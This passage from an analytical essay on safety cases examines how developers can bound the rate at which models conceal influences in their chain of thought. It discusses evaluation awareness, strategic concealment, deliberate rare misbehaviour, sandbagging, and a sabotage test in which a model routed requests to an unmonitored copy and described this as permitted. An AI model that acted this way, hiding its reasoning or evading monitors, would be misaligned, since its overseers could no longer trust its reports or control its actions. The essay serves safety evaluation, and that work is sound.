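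A bound on the undisclosed use of answer keys and professors' opinions would not have covered this. It would also have been hard to catch by reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

A secret placed in the prompt may be unrealistically hard to keep, so Anthropic suggests training a model to have a hidden goal and measuring how well it conceals that goal on ordinary tasks. This test would match the real worry more closely, and the model could also serve as a positive control.

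### Models that recognize a test

A model may disclose its influences when it thinks someone is testing it and conceal them otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

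Counting only what models write underestimates how often they are aware of being tested. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, reports that 6.5% of turns showed such signs without any mention in the text, while the model wrote about being tested in 1.1%.

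A model's awareness that it is being tested matters here only if it changes what the model discloses. Anthropic tested for a similar effect in Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal representations linked to this awareness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, but deception changed little, which is mildly reassuring. However, Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only in realistic situations.

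A simpler fix would be to leave out the cases in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on misbehaviour in coding tasks, and the comparison hardly changed. But this fix is circular for a faithfulness test, because it removes only the awareness that the model writes down, and the test is meant to find out whether the model writes down what influences it.

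More realistic tests are a better answer. For the same comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool and had each model write a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge comparing the real and simulated versions of a task side by side mistook Astra's simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. A developer could plant cues in replays like these. They still aren't perfect, because Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

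### When the model or its settings change

A bound applies only to the model that the developer tested. OpenAI measured how often three successive models could obey an instruction about their own chain of thought. In chains of similar length, GPT-5.5 did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward Astra's chains of thought to any significant extent, and it is still looking for the cause of the increase. So a property that matters for faithfulness can change greatly between versions without the developer planning it or knowing why.

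A more specific reason for caution is the error that exposed Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic traced the affected episodes to three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

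A developer who had carried over an earlier model's bound to Mythos Preview would have relied on a false premise about its training. The three affected areas also need separate tests, because an average over all tasks could hide a higher rate in them. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 would not isolate the error's effect, since the same error affected both. In April, Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

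The same model can behave differently under different settings, so a bound from long chains of thought at high reasoning effort doesn't carry over to a cheaper setting that customers may use more. At medium effort, Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all its tests at that setting, but the gap mostly narrowed where Astra wrote more. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it write less.

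### Why strategic concealment has no fixed rate

The binomial calculations assume that the probability of concealment is the same in every case. A model that conceals influences strategically does so when it predicts that it won't be caught, so the probability depends on what it can infer about its situation.

Suppose a model conceals a share *u* of influences in real use, but none when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share *r* of the tests. The rate of concealment in testing is then (1 − *r*) × *u*. After 299 cases with no concealment found, the bound on that rate is 1%, so the bound on *u* is 1%/(1 − *r*). If the model recognizes 90% of the tests, the bound on *u* is 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the test puts no limit on *u*.

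This has the same form as the correction for a judge that misses cases. But a tester can measure a judge's sensitivity on known cases, whereas a model with a reason to hide unfaithful reasoning would also have a reason to hide how well it recognizes tests. Running more cases reduces the 1% but not the uncertainty in *r*.

A model could also misbehave so rarely that no test is likely to catch it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this by asking them to perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier. Without one, every model tested stopped performing the action altogether. Mythos Preview was worse at the task than the two older models.

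A model could also wait for a good opportunity. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt the secret tasks in SHADE-Arena only if it was confident of success. The model attempted only one of the tasks and completed it unnoticed in about 35% of attempts, well above its usual rate. The same instruction lowered its success on a second test, so the first result may have been a coincidence.

In April, Anthropic concluded that one model, Mythos Preview, probably could not carry out either strategy reliably. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests when told to, without being detected even by monitors built to catch this.

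All these experiments measure what a model can do when it tries, not how often it does so unprompted. If a developer can show that a model cannot hide a certain kind of reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the model recognizes the test.

### What a model cannot do silently

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model may write down its reasoning because it tends to or because it has to. A planted-cue test mostly measures the tendency, since a model can copy an answer key without writing out any reasoning. A model could lose this tendency in training or override it on purpose, but it can't override a limit on what it can compute without writing.

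The limit comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can also move across to later tokens, but never back down the stack. To do more work on a result from the top layer, starting again at the bottom, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in. In a model with 100 layers that can each do one step, a calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, would have to pass through the text at least nine times.

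The full argument needs four premises:

1. The model can continue a long chain of dependent steps only by writing.
2. The harmful act requires such a chain.
3. The written steps mean what they appear to mean.
4. The monitor sees everything the model writes, including tool calls and notes to itself.

Models benefit only slightly from filler text, which is consistent with the first premise. Each extra token allows more computation, but it passes through the same number of layers, so the chain of dependent steps gets no longer. A new model design could make that premise false. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has warned that scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself without writing text, could destroy monitorability.

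The second premise is getting weaker. Astra can do far more with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. OpenAI cites the UK AI Security Institute's suggestion that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. Anthropic has no broad survey of which dangerous tasks its models can complete without writing out their reasoning, and it notes that subtle sandbagging may not take much step-by-step reasoning.

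On the third premise, OpenAI found that Astra could not hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. This is another null result, which a paraphrase test with a margin could turn into a limit on how much hidden text contributes.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning will appear, and the incriminating part may not. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to sabotage the company's systems without being noticed. Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a permitted test alongside its ordinary work. The monitor processed all the steps but did not rate them suspicious enough to flag.

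A bound from a representative test and the argument from necessity therefore cover different cases:

| | The act needs written reasoning | The act does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not trying to hide | Test bound, necessity argument | Test bound |
| The model is trying to hide | Necessity argument | Neither |

The last cell grows as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers need other safeguards for this cell, such as monitors that also check the model's actions. In OpenAI's sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor that had access to both its actions and its reasoning. Actions are less informative about sandbagging, because deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest mistake.

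### Combining the doubts

A safety case has to combine the bound with the premises needed to apply it beyond the test to real use. Barrett and colleagues recommend Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby in which checking the logic comes before assigning any probabilities. Reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, such as the possibility that the model recognized the test. Until the developer has refuted a defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

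The developer only then estimates how likely each premise is to be true and combines the estimates. One way is to multiply them, which assumes that the premises are independent. The other is to add up each premise's chance of being false and subtract the total from 1. This second method doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one premise is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the premises are related.

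Suppose that a developer's claim about faithfulness rests on four premises, with invented degrees of belief:

| Premise | Original test | Much larger test |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the limit on cases like those tested | 95% | 99.9% |
| The test cases represent real use | 85% | 85% |
| The model discloses as much in use as in tests | 80% | 80% |
| Later changes have not affected the rate | 98% | 98% |
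| **Product** | 63% | 67% |
| **One minus the sum of doubts** | 58% | 63% |

The larger test almost eliminates the statistical doubt but raises confidence in the conclusion by only 4 or 5 points. The developer would gain more by making the test cases harder to recognize.

The precise numbers deserve little trust. Barrett and colleagues point out that each added premise lowers the total, so a careful argument that states its assumptions can score worse than a careless one that doesn't. Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments for this, but they bring back the subjectivity the numbers were supposed to reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems. The calculation can still show which doubt to work on next.

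### Keeping the rate below the limit after release

In their debate-based safety case, by contrast, Buhl and colleagues make separate claims about the error rate in training and in use, rather than assuming that the training result will still hold. In their proposal, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. If training works as intended, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, *ε*′. The second claim is that the error rate will stay below a slightly higher limit, *ε*, after release.

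To support that claim, the developer uses debate to evaluate every answer the model gives in use and retrains the model at regular intervals, so that a shift in the tasks or in the model's behaviour leads to a correction. This works only if little can go wrong between retrainings, measured as the greatest loss that one decision could cause multiplied by the number of decisions in that period. If a single error could be catastrophic, the correction would come too late. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, partly because a model might avoid exploring some strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced.

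Using this method for faithfulness would be risky because it would mean rewarding the chain of thought. A developer can adopt the continued checking but leave out the retraining. Suppose it plants cues in replays of recent tasks until it has 100 cases each week in which a cue influenced the model, and raises an alarm if the model fails to disclose that influence in 4 or more. If the true rate of nondisclosure is 1%, there will be about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the check has a 74% chance of detecting the rise in the first week and a 93% chance within two. The harm the model could do in those two weeks must still be tolerable.

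### Wording the claim

A bounded claim should state where it applies and when it stops applying. Using the earlier example of a judge that flagged none of 299 cases and caught 70 of 100 known unfaithful ones, a developer that had registered a limit of 3% could write:

> We are 95% confident that, on coding tasks like those our customers submitted in September 2026, version 4.2 of the model fails to disclose at most 3% of the planted cues that change its answers. This bound applies at medium reasoning effort, with the standard tools and the mix of cues in our registered protocol. The judge, a named model with a published prompt, flagged none of 299 influenced cases, each from a different task. It caught 70 of 100 cases known to be unfaithful. We assume that it detects other omissions equally well and that the model does not disclose more when it recognizes a test. The claim expires on 31 March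 2027, or earlier if we retrain the model, change its reasoning settings or tools, learn that training rewarded its chain of thought, or receive an alarm from our weekly check.

The upper bound from these counts is about 2.0%, below the registered limit. A customer who wants to use the model for medical questions can see that the claim doesn't cover that use.

The expiry date is a judgement, because the 299 cases don't show how long customers will keep submitting similar tasks. The list of events matters more than the date. The cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating to "low" in August, which it could do because it reviews that rating regularly. A bound without an expiry clause could stay in a safety case long after its evidence had gone out of date.
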